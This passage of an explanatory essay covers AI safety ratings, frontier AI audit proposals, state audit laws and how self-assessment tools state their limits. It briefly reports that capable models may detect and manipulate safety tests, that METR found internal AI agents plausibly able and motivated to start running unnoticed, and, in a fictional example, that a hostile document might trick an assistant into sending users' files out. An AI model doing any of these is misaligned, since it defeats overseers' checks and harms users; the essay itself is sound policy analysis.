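| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | C- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | C- | F | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | F | No |
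| Mistral | F (0.33) | D- | F | No |

Every company's lowest or joint lowest grade was for existential safety, meaning its plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. This is the most worrying result, and the overall grades hide it. Anthropic, for example, got a D+ for existential safety but a C+ overall because it does well at sharing information.

Small differences between the grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02 points, and the institute calls the new grade a C+ in one place in its own text.

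The Index is independent of the companies, but it relies mainly on public documents, many of them written by the companies, and on a 35-question survey that they fill in themselves. The institute says it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also admits that it is hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that merely discloses little.

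The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. This may be because careful companies are more open, but answering also raises a company's score directly because it is one of the 37 indicators. ESG ratings have a similar problem when raters mark a company down for leaving a question blank.

The institute's views affect the grades too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several of its experts share its concerns. The institute organized a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and one indicator is whether a company endorsed it. A company could have good safety practices and still disagree with the call. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalizes companies that release their models for anyone to run,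 because their customers can add the safety controls they need.

A pessimistic panel would probably give every company low grades, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the grades. Mistral's complaint does bear on the ranking, because it concerns a criterion that affects some companies more than others. But it doesn't explain why Mistral has published no safety framework.

The Index is most useful for its detailed findings, many of which a reader can check. For example, OpenAI's leaders can override its internal safety advisers, and OpenAI disclosed that it had used a model widely inside the company for some time before outside testing finished. The experts also found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests.

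### When a safety score mostly measures ability

Part of the Index comes from benchmarks, which are standard tests that anyone with access to a model can run. They depend less on a company's word, but they may not measure safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues gave each of dozens of models a single score for general capability and compared it with the model's results on safety benchmarks. On many of these, including popular tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge, more capable models did better. A company could therefore present a bigger model's higher score as progress on safety. Other benchmarks, such as tests of whether a model flatters its users, did not follow this pattern. Ren and colleagues urged designers of new safety tests to report how closely the scores track capability.

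Two years later, the Future of Life Institute still used four sets of benchmarks, but it told readers to treat the results as a minimum. Its experts described passing the benchmarks as "basic functionality", and one accused companies of marketing their products as safer when they differ only marginally on the largest risks. The 2026 edition added indicators for serious incidents and military use, which do not depend on test scores.

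A newer difficulty is that a capable model may detect that it is being tested. Anthropic says it can't guarantee that it will keep meeting its own standard on misalignment, partly because AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Even an honest developer with full access to a model may therefore misjudge it.

### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that outside auditors use confidential information to verify what companies say about safety and security. Audits vary widely in depth, so the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence a given audit deserves. Depending on the level, auditors might examine a model's internal workings, training records and the minutes of safety decisions.

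| Level | What the auditor may see | Confidence it warrants |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some confidential information, much of it selected by the company, mainly about particular systems | Limited, because the conclusions depend heavily on what the company supplied |
| AAL-2 | Much more confidential material over several months, including how the company makes decisions, plus interviews with staff | Greater, and extends to the company as a whole |
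| AAL-3 | A still wider range of systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | High, but not enough to rule out serious deception |
| AAL-4 | Enough to detect deliberate concealment | Very high, because the auditor can rule out serious deception |

METR's review of the February report shows the difference between the first two levels. METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees, so it had to trust the company's account of what was said. An AAL-2 auditor could have interviewed the employees.

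Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it for all frontier developers, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They say the two highest levels aren't yet feasible, so for now even the best audit can't rule out that a company is hiding something important. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change, since a model update can make an accurate finding misleading within days.

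### Access, secrecy, cost and supply

Auditors need access that companies can refuse, though some companies have granted it voluntarily. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without anyone's knowledge, at least on a small scale. This unwelcome finding suggests that voluntary access can be useful, but nothing obliges the companies to grant it again.

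Companies also have good reasons for secrecy. A leaked description of a model's security could help someone steal it, and details of how a company trains its models would be valuable to rivals. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only a few auditors see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises, and publishing a shortened report while the board gets the full one. Financial auditors and security testers already work under similar restrictions. The public would still have to trust the auditor about whatever the shortened report leaves out.

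Nobody knows what a deep audit would cost, because nobody has done one at the higher levels. The fee is unlikely to be a problem for the largest developers, since even $5 million would be only 1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. Senior researchers' time and any delay to a launch might cost much more.

The supply of auditors is a harder problem, because auditors need to understand frontier models well and most people who do already work for the developers or may want to. The proposal calls for accreditation, waiting periods before people switch between auditing and industry, and a body that audits the auditors. Some of the people behind it work for organizations that could do the audits, so they may benefit from the demand. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, report that industry and government leaders ranked protocols for auditing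 AI companies seventh among the field's most important security needs. They also disclose that three of them work for a firm that sells such audits.

An auditor who gets past these obstacles may find that the staff can't explain their own work. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note that AI writes at least 75% of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and quote an OpenAI researcher who says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose that an independent examiner pick an important piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If the staff couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. A company can hardly assess a system properly if none of its staff understand how they built it. The audits would slow companies down, though, and a team that understands its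 code perfectly could still build something dangerous.

### What state law requires

In the United States, parts of this voluntary system are becoming law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires a published framework but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither state requires an independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's law, unlike California's, has no whistleblower protections.

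Illinois's SB 315 goes further. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it also takes effect on January 1, 2027, with a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. From January 1, 2028, frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

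The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as a move from transparency toward outside verification. It is an improvement, but the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law's framework requirements, and the developer still writes the framework. The law requires the framework to cover certain subjects, including how the developer defines its thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses the thresholds, so one with lax thresholds could pass its audit. The developer also hires and pays the auditor, which was part of the problem in Gujarat.

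The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a company breaks its own framework. For a company just above the revenue limit, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty may be too small to change a decision about a valuable model, but it gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises to specific ones. Breaking a voluntary policy isn't automatically a violation, because Anthropic says it handles legal requirements that differ from its policy in separate documents.

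Illinois would accept compliance with an equivalent federal law in place of its own audit requirement only if the federal law also required independent audits.

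## Stating the limits of an AI risk tool so that it is not read as certification

The new audit laws will apply only to the largest AI developers. Most organizations will continue to assess their AI themselves, and people who see the result will often have no other evidence to judge by. The makers of self-assessment tools generally know what their tools can't show, and most have written it down, but often on a page that people reading the result never open.

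### Where four tools state their limits

The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) is a questionnaire from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission. An organization answers questions about its AI system on seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and the web version charts how well the system meets each one. The instructions, *How to complete ALTAI*, say that the group's members do not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the requirements. The instructions also say that the results reflect the organization's own judgment and are only meant to help it find areas for improvement.

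The tool shows the results only to the user, so the group presumably didn't expect outsiders to see the chart. But a user can paste it into a sales presentation without the instructions. The European Commission also sounds more confident in public than the expert group does in its disclaimer, saying the list will help ensure that people benefit from AI without being exposed to unnecessary risks.

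Singapore's AI Verify combines technical tests of a model with a checklist about how the company manages it. MDDI's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency*, the ministry's 2022 launch announcement, states the main limit, which is that the toolkit does not guarantee that a tested system is completely safe or free from risks or biases. IMDA, the agency that developed the toolkit, repeats this on its page *About artificial intelligence (AI)*. But the AI Verify Foundation, which is now in charge of the toolkit, gives no such warning on its page *AI Verify Testing Framework*. In the headline, it invites companies to show that their AI is "Responsible, Safe, and Aligned with Global Standards".

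AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023) is a sample report on an invented model that predicts whether borrowers will default. It gives no total score. The company answered "Yes" to 32 of the 85 checks on its procedures, "No" to 29 and "Not Applicable" to 24, and the report lists the measures the company did not fully carry out. It also identifies the exact model file and the date. A buyer who receives all 19 pages therefore learns a good deal about what is missing, although the report leaves out the government's sentence about guarantees.

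The summary shows "3 / 3" technical tests "successfully run", which means only that the software finished running them. A busy reader could easily take this for a perfect score, but in one of the tests the model's accuracy fell from 50% to 26% when the software deliberately altered the data. In an annex, the same two accuracy figures are followed by a statement that performance was the same on both sets of data, presumably because of a mistake in the template. Toolmakers should test their automatically generated text as carefully as their software.

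NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has a different problem because it produces no result. Dotan and colleagues point out that NIST did not intend it as guidance on how to judge whether an organization follows it. A company therefore has no official score to exaggerate, but it can still advertise that it is "aligned with the NIST framework", and a buyer has no official test for checking that claim. Dotan and colleagues built their maturity model partly to fill this gap. They warn that misuse of the model could give "a false assurance of compliance", but the warning is near the end of an academic paper, and someone who sees only a score of 4 won't know about it.

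### What happened to the "Low" label

The US defense method had the bluntest statement of limits of the four. The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) assigns "Low" confidence to a contractor's own score because it is self-generated. Confidence is "Medium" if trained government staff have reviewed the contractor's written security plan, and "High" if they have also verified that the contractor follows it. All three kinds of assessment use the same point scale, so only the confidence label shows that a 104 from government inspectors deserves much more trust than a 104 from a contractor's own staff.

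*NIST SP 800–171 DoD Assessment Requirements* (2022), the contract rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, repeats the manual's label in its definition of a self-assessment. But contractors did not have to enter the label with their results. The department asked them for the assessment date, the total score, the systems covered and the date by which they expected to reach 110.

The label has since largely disappeared. According to *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*, a summary by the law firm Miles & Stockbridge, the department removed all references to these self-assessments from the clause as of February 1, 2026. That presumably removed the "Low" wording too. Under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40*, a contractor that assesses itself now receives a status such as "Final Level 2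 (Self)".

The new wording is better in one way, because "(Self)" is part of the status and appears wherever the status does. But it shows officials only who did the assessment, while "Low" also indicated how much to trust the result. The word "Final" and the "Certification" in the program's name both suggest something stronger. Five months after the change, the department suspended its outside assessments. Under the Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*, its buyers can now require only the self-assessed levels, which makes the missing "Low" label more important.

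### Why explaining an audit doesn't correct its readers

Accountants have struggled with a similar problem for decades. In a clean audit opinion, the auditor concludes with reasonable, but not absolute, assurance that a company's accounts are free of major misstatements. Many people take it to mean that the company is honest and financially healthy. Researchers use the term "audit expectation gap" for the difference between what the public expects of auditors and what auditors deliver.

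Brenda Porter surveyed auditors, company officers, financial professionals and members of the public in New Zealand for *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap* (1993). She attributed 34% of the gap to unreasonable expectations, 50% to duties that the public could reasonably expect but that the rules did not require, and 16% to auditors doing their existing duties badly. These shares depend on how Porter decided which expectations were reasonable, but they suggest that explaining audits better could close at most about a third of the gap.

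Explaining an assessment may not correct readers' misunderstandings of it. International standards required auditors to describe their responsibilities and how an audit works in their reports. In *The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap* (2012), Anna Gold, Ulfert Gronewold and Christiane Pott gave German auditors, financial analysts and students either a full report with these explanations or the opinion alone. The explanations did not narrow the gap between auditors' and users' views of auditors' responsibilities.

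Statements of a tool's limits probably fail partly because people skip them. Glen Gray and colleagues held focus groups with people who prepare, audit and use company accounts for *Perceptions and Misperceptions Regarding the Unqualified Auditor's Report* (2011). Users said they valued the audit but generally did not read the whole report, and mostly checked whether the opinion was clean and which firm had signed it. Readers of an AI risk report will probably check its color rating and logo in the same way.

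Porter's larger category matters for AI tools too. A small business may see a green score and assume that someone has tested the product for leaks. That misreads the score, but it is reasonable to want such a test. The toolmaker can correct the misreading with better wording, but someone still has to test the product.

### Experiments with disclaimers

Research on advertising gives little reason to trust a standard disclaimer. *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising* (2012), by Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, reviews 18 relevant experiments. Mandatory disclaimers increased confusion in all of them, and were useless or harmful in the 15 that measured perceptions, attitudes or decisions. Green and Armstrong were not entirely detached, because they also ran an experiment for a court case about such a disclaimer.

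Dietary supplements in the United States must carry a notice that the Food and Drug Administration has not evaluated the maker's health claims. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues reviewed the research on this notice and stated their conclusion in the title of their 2015 article, *Mandatory Disclaimers on Dietary Supplements Do Not Reliably Communicate the Intended Issues*. Like the usual limit statement on an AI tool, the notice tells readers that an official check did not happen but not what could be wrong with the product.

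More specific wording can work better. American advertisements for investment funds warn that past performance does not guarantee future results. Molly Mercer, Alan Palmiter and Ahmed Taha tested this warning in *Worthless Warnings?* (2010) and found that it did not make people less willing to invest in a fund with high past returns, or lower their expectations of it. A stronger warning that high returns generally don't last was much more effective. It corrected the belief that high returns would continue, which people can hold without thinking those returns are guaranteed, as most never did.

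For an AI assistant, a specific warning such as "Nobody has tested whether this assistant can leak your files" is stronger than a general one such as "This is not a certification."

A disclaimer can also make the person who gives it less careful. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high. When they had to disclose this, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24, and the people they advised did not discount it enough. The advisers may have felt that a warning entitled them to exaggerate. A sales team could likewise feel entitled to exaggerate what a score means when a statement of its limits appears underneath.

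### Stating uncertainty in numbers and in words

Toolmakers may fear that admitting uncertainty will make people distrust the whole result. Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter tested this in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020). They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Some participants saw only a figure on a topic such as immigration or global warming, while others also saw a range or a statement that the figure was uncertain.

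People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. This is reassuring for a statistics office whose figures deserve trust, but less so for a self-assessment, because readers *should* trust an unchecked score less. If showing a range hardly lowers their trust, the designer of an AI tool can't rely on a range alone.

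A study from the same research group, *The Effects of Quality of Evidence Communication on Perception of Public Health Information About COVID-19* (2021), tested something closer to the "Low" label. Claudia Schneider and colleagues showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about whether eye protection reduces the spread of COVID-19. Some learned that the quality of the evidence was low, some that it was high, and others nothing about its quality. Those who saw "low" trusted the information less than those who saw no label, by a quarter of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.25). With a difference of that size, about 60% of people who saw no label would trust the information more than the average person who saw "low", compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

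People who saw no quality label responded about the same as people who saw "high", as if they assumed the evidence was good. This is probably the best argument for putting a confidence label on every self-assessed result. The effect is small, however, and a business buyer with a contract at stake may respond differently.

None of these experiments tested an AI risk tool. The closest is probably *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), for which Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. They found that certification labels increased people's trust in AI systems and willingness to use them, especially when the stakes were high, but they did not test whether a statement of limits would correct a false impression. It seems that nobody has published such a test for the result of an AI self-assessment, so any argument for a particular design relies on analogy.

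### Design choices and their costs

A tool's name is the only statement of its limits that people can't leave out when they mention it. ALTAI has "trustworthy" in its name, AI Verify has "verify" and the Pentagon's program has "certification", so readers see the promise before any disclaimer. A name like "AI security self-assessment" at least shows who did the assessing. But a buyer told to find a "certified" or "compliant" supplier may never look at a tool with a dull name, which may lead the supplier to pick a competing tool. A government or trade association can accept that risk more easily than a start-up can.

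*Findings in place of a total* show bad results that an average would hide. They also show patterns that a single total would hide. Dotan and colleagues suggest that a company that scores well on policies but badly on finding, measuring and managing its risks may be ethics washing. But buyers with 50 suppliers can't read 50 lists of findings closely and may calculate a total of their own. From the AI Verify sample, a buyer could calculate that the company has done 38% of the 85 checks, or 52% excluding those marked "Not Applicable". If the company changed ten of its "No" answers to "Not Applicable", the second figure would rise to 63% with no change in its conduct. A toolmaker can help by putting the most serious finding first, so that buyers have something short to compare.

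A tool that gives a total score should withhold it when essential information is missing. Under the defense method, a contractor with no written security plan gets no score, only a finding that the assessment could not be completed because information was incomplete. This is much better than a low score, which would imply that someone had been able to measure the contractor's security.

A *confidence label beside each answer* makes it harder to quote the answer without showing how well it is supported. The defense department's three levels are a good model because they depend on what someone did to check the answer, not on how sure the respondent feels. But nearly every answer in a self-assessment could be labeled "Low", and readers would soon stop noticing the word. The label is most useful where some answers have better support than others. Readers could also take "Security: 5, Low" to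 mean that security is low, so "Security: 5, unchecked" would be clearer.

A *count of the answers an outsider checked*, such as "An outsider checked 8 of 40 answers", is easy to understand and more specific than "independently reviewed", which could describe one answer or all of them. But a firm could ask the outsider to check only the eight easiest answers, so the report should also state who chose the answers and how many of those checked were wrong. A firm that can't afford even a small check has to report zero, which may seem harsh but is accurate. A buyer can then decide whether that matters for a low-risk product.

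Stating an *expiry date and the system's version* limits how long a result can mislead. In a comment quoted in NTIA's *Proof of claims and trustworthiness*, the Center for Democracy & Technology argues that checks before release are not enough, because they may miss how a system behaves in use. Under UL Solutions' *Service Terms for AI Safety Certificate Services* (2026), the testing company's certificates expire automatically after three years, and the company also does yearly follow-up checks. Because expiry is automatic, nobody has to decide to withdraw a certificate. A defense contractor's self-assessed status can also last up to three years, but only if the contractor's compliance hasn't changed and a company official reaffirms it every year. The contractor judges this itself, so a wrong score can still stand for months, as MORSECORP's did.

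Three years is far too long for a result to stay valid for most AI products. Tying the result to a version solves this, but a product that changes every week would then need a new assessment every week. A sensible compromise is a fixed expiry date no more than six or twelve months away, with earlier expiry if the company changes the underlying model or gives the system access to new kinds of data.

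Issuing no badge is the simplest choice, and the one that companies will like least. A badge encourages people to trust the product without reading anything, and small print can hardly fix that. The Cloud Security Alliance prints "Self-assessment" beside the AI badge in its register, but it can't make a company do the same on its own website. A badge can also lead a curious buyer to the full answers. A plain link saying "Read our self-assessment" would do this too, though fewer people would probably notice it.

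Finally, *terms of use* can forbid marketing claims. Certifiers already do this. UL Solutions' *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) forbid customers from using the company's marks without written permission, and state that certification to ISO 42001 neither approves any specific AI system nor guarantees its safety. A customer that has passed an outside audit therefore accepts stricter written limits than most users of a free questionnaire do. But the customer's buyers will probably never read those terms, and a toolmaker has to find violations and be willing to act on them. A government department could do this, but a small nonprofit offering a free download probably couldn't.

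A complete ban on publicity would also prevent a company from publishing an honest account of its weaknesses. The AI Verify Foundation has a more useful rule, under which only unmodified reports count as AI Verify reports. A toolmaker could go further and let companies publish the result only as a whole page.

The best places to start stating a tool's limits are probably its name, the order of its findings and the count of checked answers. All three are part of the result, so they work even if nobody reads the manual or enforces the terms.

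### The case for scores and rewards

A serious objection to such modest designs is that hardly anyone will use a tool that offers no score or reward. Completing a questionnaire takes staff time, and a manager will want something to show for it. Scores also motivate people, because a team can see its number rise. A slightly misleading badge might leave customers safer if it leads a company to fix three security gaps it would otherwise have left open.

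Some evidence supports this. Respondents to the UK's consultation mostly liked the incentive of government contracts, and few websites carried BBBOnLine's stricter privacy seal. A firm that publishes a 1 for security could also lose customers to a rival that has the same weakness and doesn't mention it. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, reports a laboratory experiment in which one player could reveal a number to another or hide it. Players tended to hide bad numbers, and the others were not suspicious enough when they saw no number.

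The objection is strongest against tools that offer nothing, but a toolmaker can give a team a private score to track its progress and publish only the findings. A company might still quote its private score in a sales pitch, but that would break the tool's terms. Buyers can also reward suppliers for allowing checks rather than for scoring well, for example by shortening the contract process for any supplier that lets an outsider test ten random answers. A supplier with weak security could earn that reward by reporting its weaknesses honestly.

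A single toolmaker can't make its rivals state their tools' limits. That takes a large buyer, or a group of them, that asks every supplier for the same page of limits and treats a missing page as a bad sign. Without such buyers, a tool that states its limits will probably have fewer users. That is a loss, but a popular badge does harm too if it persuades customers to give their files to an insecure product.

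### One result, rewritten

The invented firm that sells an AI assistant to small businesses gave itself 5 for governance, 5 for documentation, 4 for testing and 1 for security. Its website shows the plain average:

**AI Trust Score: 3.75 out of 5 (GREEN)**

A customer can't tell from this who gave the score, when they gave it, which version it applies to, or that security is at the bottom of the scale. The firm could publish the following page instead. The details are also fictional.

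| Part of the page | Text |
|---|---|
| Heading | Our own assessment of our AI assistant, version 4.2 (November 2, 2026) |
| Most serious finding | Our security is at the lowest of five levels. The assistant can open every file in your account, and we have not tested whether a hostile document could trick it into sending your files to a stranger. Do not connect files that you could not afford to leak. |
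| Who checked this | We wrote all 40 answers ourselves. An outside reviewer picked 8 at random and compared them with our records. One was wrong. Nobody outside the firm has judged whether the assistant is safe. |
| Security | We rate ourselves 1 of 5. The reviewer checked 2 of 10 answers. We plan to test for the problem above by January 31, 2027. |
| Testing | We rate ourselves 4 of 5. The reviewer checked 2 of 10 answers. We had said that we repeat all our tests before every release, but we skipped them twice this year. We have lowered this rating from 5. |
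| Governance | We rate ourselves 5 of 5. The reviewer checked 3 of 10 answers. This rating covers how we manage the product, not how safe it is. |
| Documentation | We rate ourselves 5 of 5. The reviewer checked 1 of 10 answers. |
| Expires | May 2, 2027, or when we release version 4.3, if that is sooner |
| Sharing | Anyone may share this page as a whole. We do not use the ratings in advertising. |

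The page has no total, color or badge. The most flattering sentence a salesperson could quote from it is "We rate ourselves 5 of 5", which still shows that the firm rated itself. A dishonest salesperson could shorten this to "5 of 5 for governance", but a regulator or an angry customer could then point to the missing words. The green 3.75, by contrast, is misleading even when the firm quotes it exactly.

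The customer also learns to keep sensitive files away from the assistant for now. This is more useful than a general warning that the assessment has limits, and it follows the lesson of the investment fund experiment.

The page still has problems. Only eight answers were checked and one was wrong, so at the usual 95% level as many as 17 of the original 40 could have been wrong. The firm could print that figure too, though many readers would probably learn more from the example of the skipped tests. A firm might also refuse to publish a page that describes an untested weakness, because attackers can read it. It could then describe the danger in less detail, as long as it kept the rating and the advice about files.

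### A small reader test

The firm's staff can't judge whether the page works, because they already know what it means. They could find out by recruiting 200 people who choose software for small businesses and showing each person one of the two versions, chosen at random, for two minutes. They would then take the page away and ask one question: "What does this result prove about the assistant?" The possible answers would be:

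- An independent organization has found the assistant safe.
- The assistant meets an official standard.
- The firm has rated itself, and this does not prove that the assistant is safe.
- I don't know.

The third answer is correct for both versions. The first two count as misreadings because the reader has mistaken a self-assessment for some kind of approval.

The firm should decide before the test what would count as failure. Suppose it wants fewer than 10% of readers to misread the new page. With 100 readers for each version, the new page should fail if five or more choose one of the first two answers. If the true misreading rate were 10%, the page would have only about a 2% chance of passing, so a page that passes is very likely below the limit. A page that only 2% of readers misread would pass about 95% of the time.

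If a firm can find only 30 readers for the new page, it would have to fail the page after a single misreading to be about as strict as the larger test. Even the good page would then fail almost half the time, so the larger test is worth the extra cost if the firm can afford it.

The green version is there for comparison. If 40 of its 100 readers think someone has approved the assistant, and only three readers of the new page do, the redesign has helped. If hardly anyone misreads the green version either, the participants may know more about AI assessments than the firm's real customers, and the firm should repeat the test with less experienced buyers.

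If the new page fails, the firm should change it and test it on new people, without making the question easier. It could start by asking the people who misread the page which words misled them. They might point to a phrase nobody at the firm had thought about, such as "outside reviewer".
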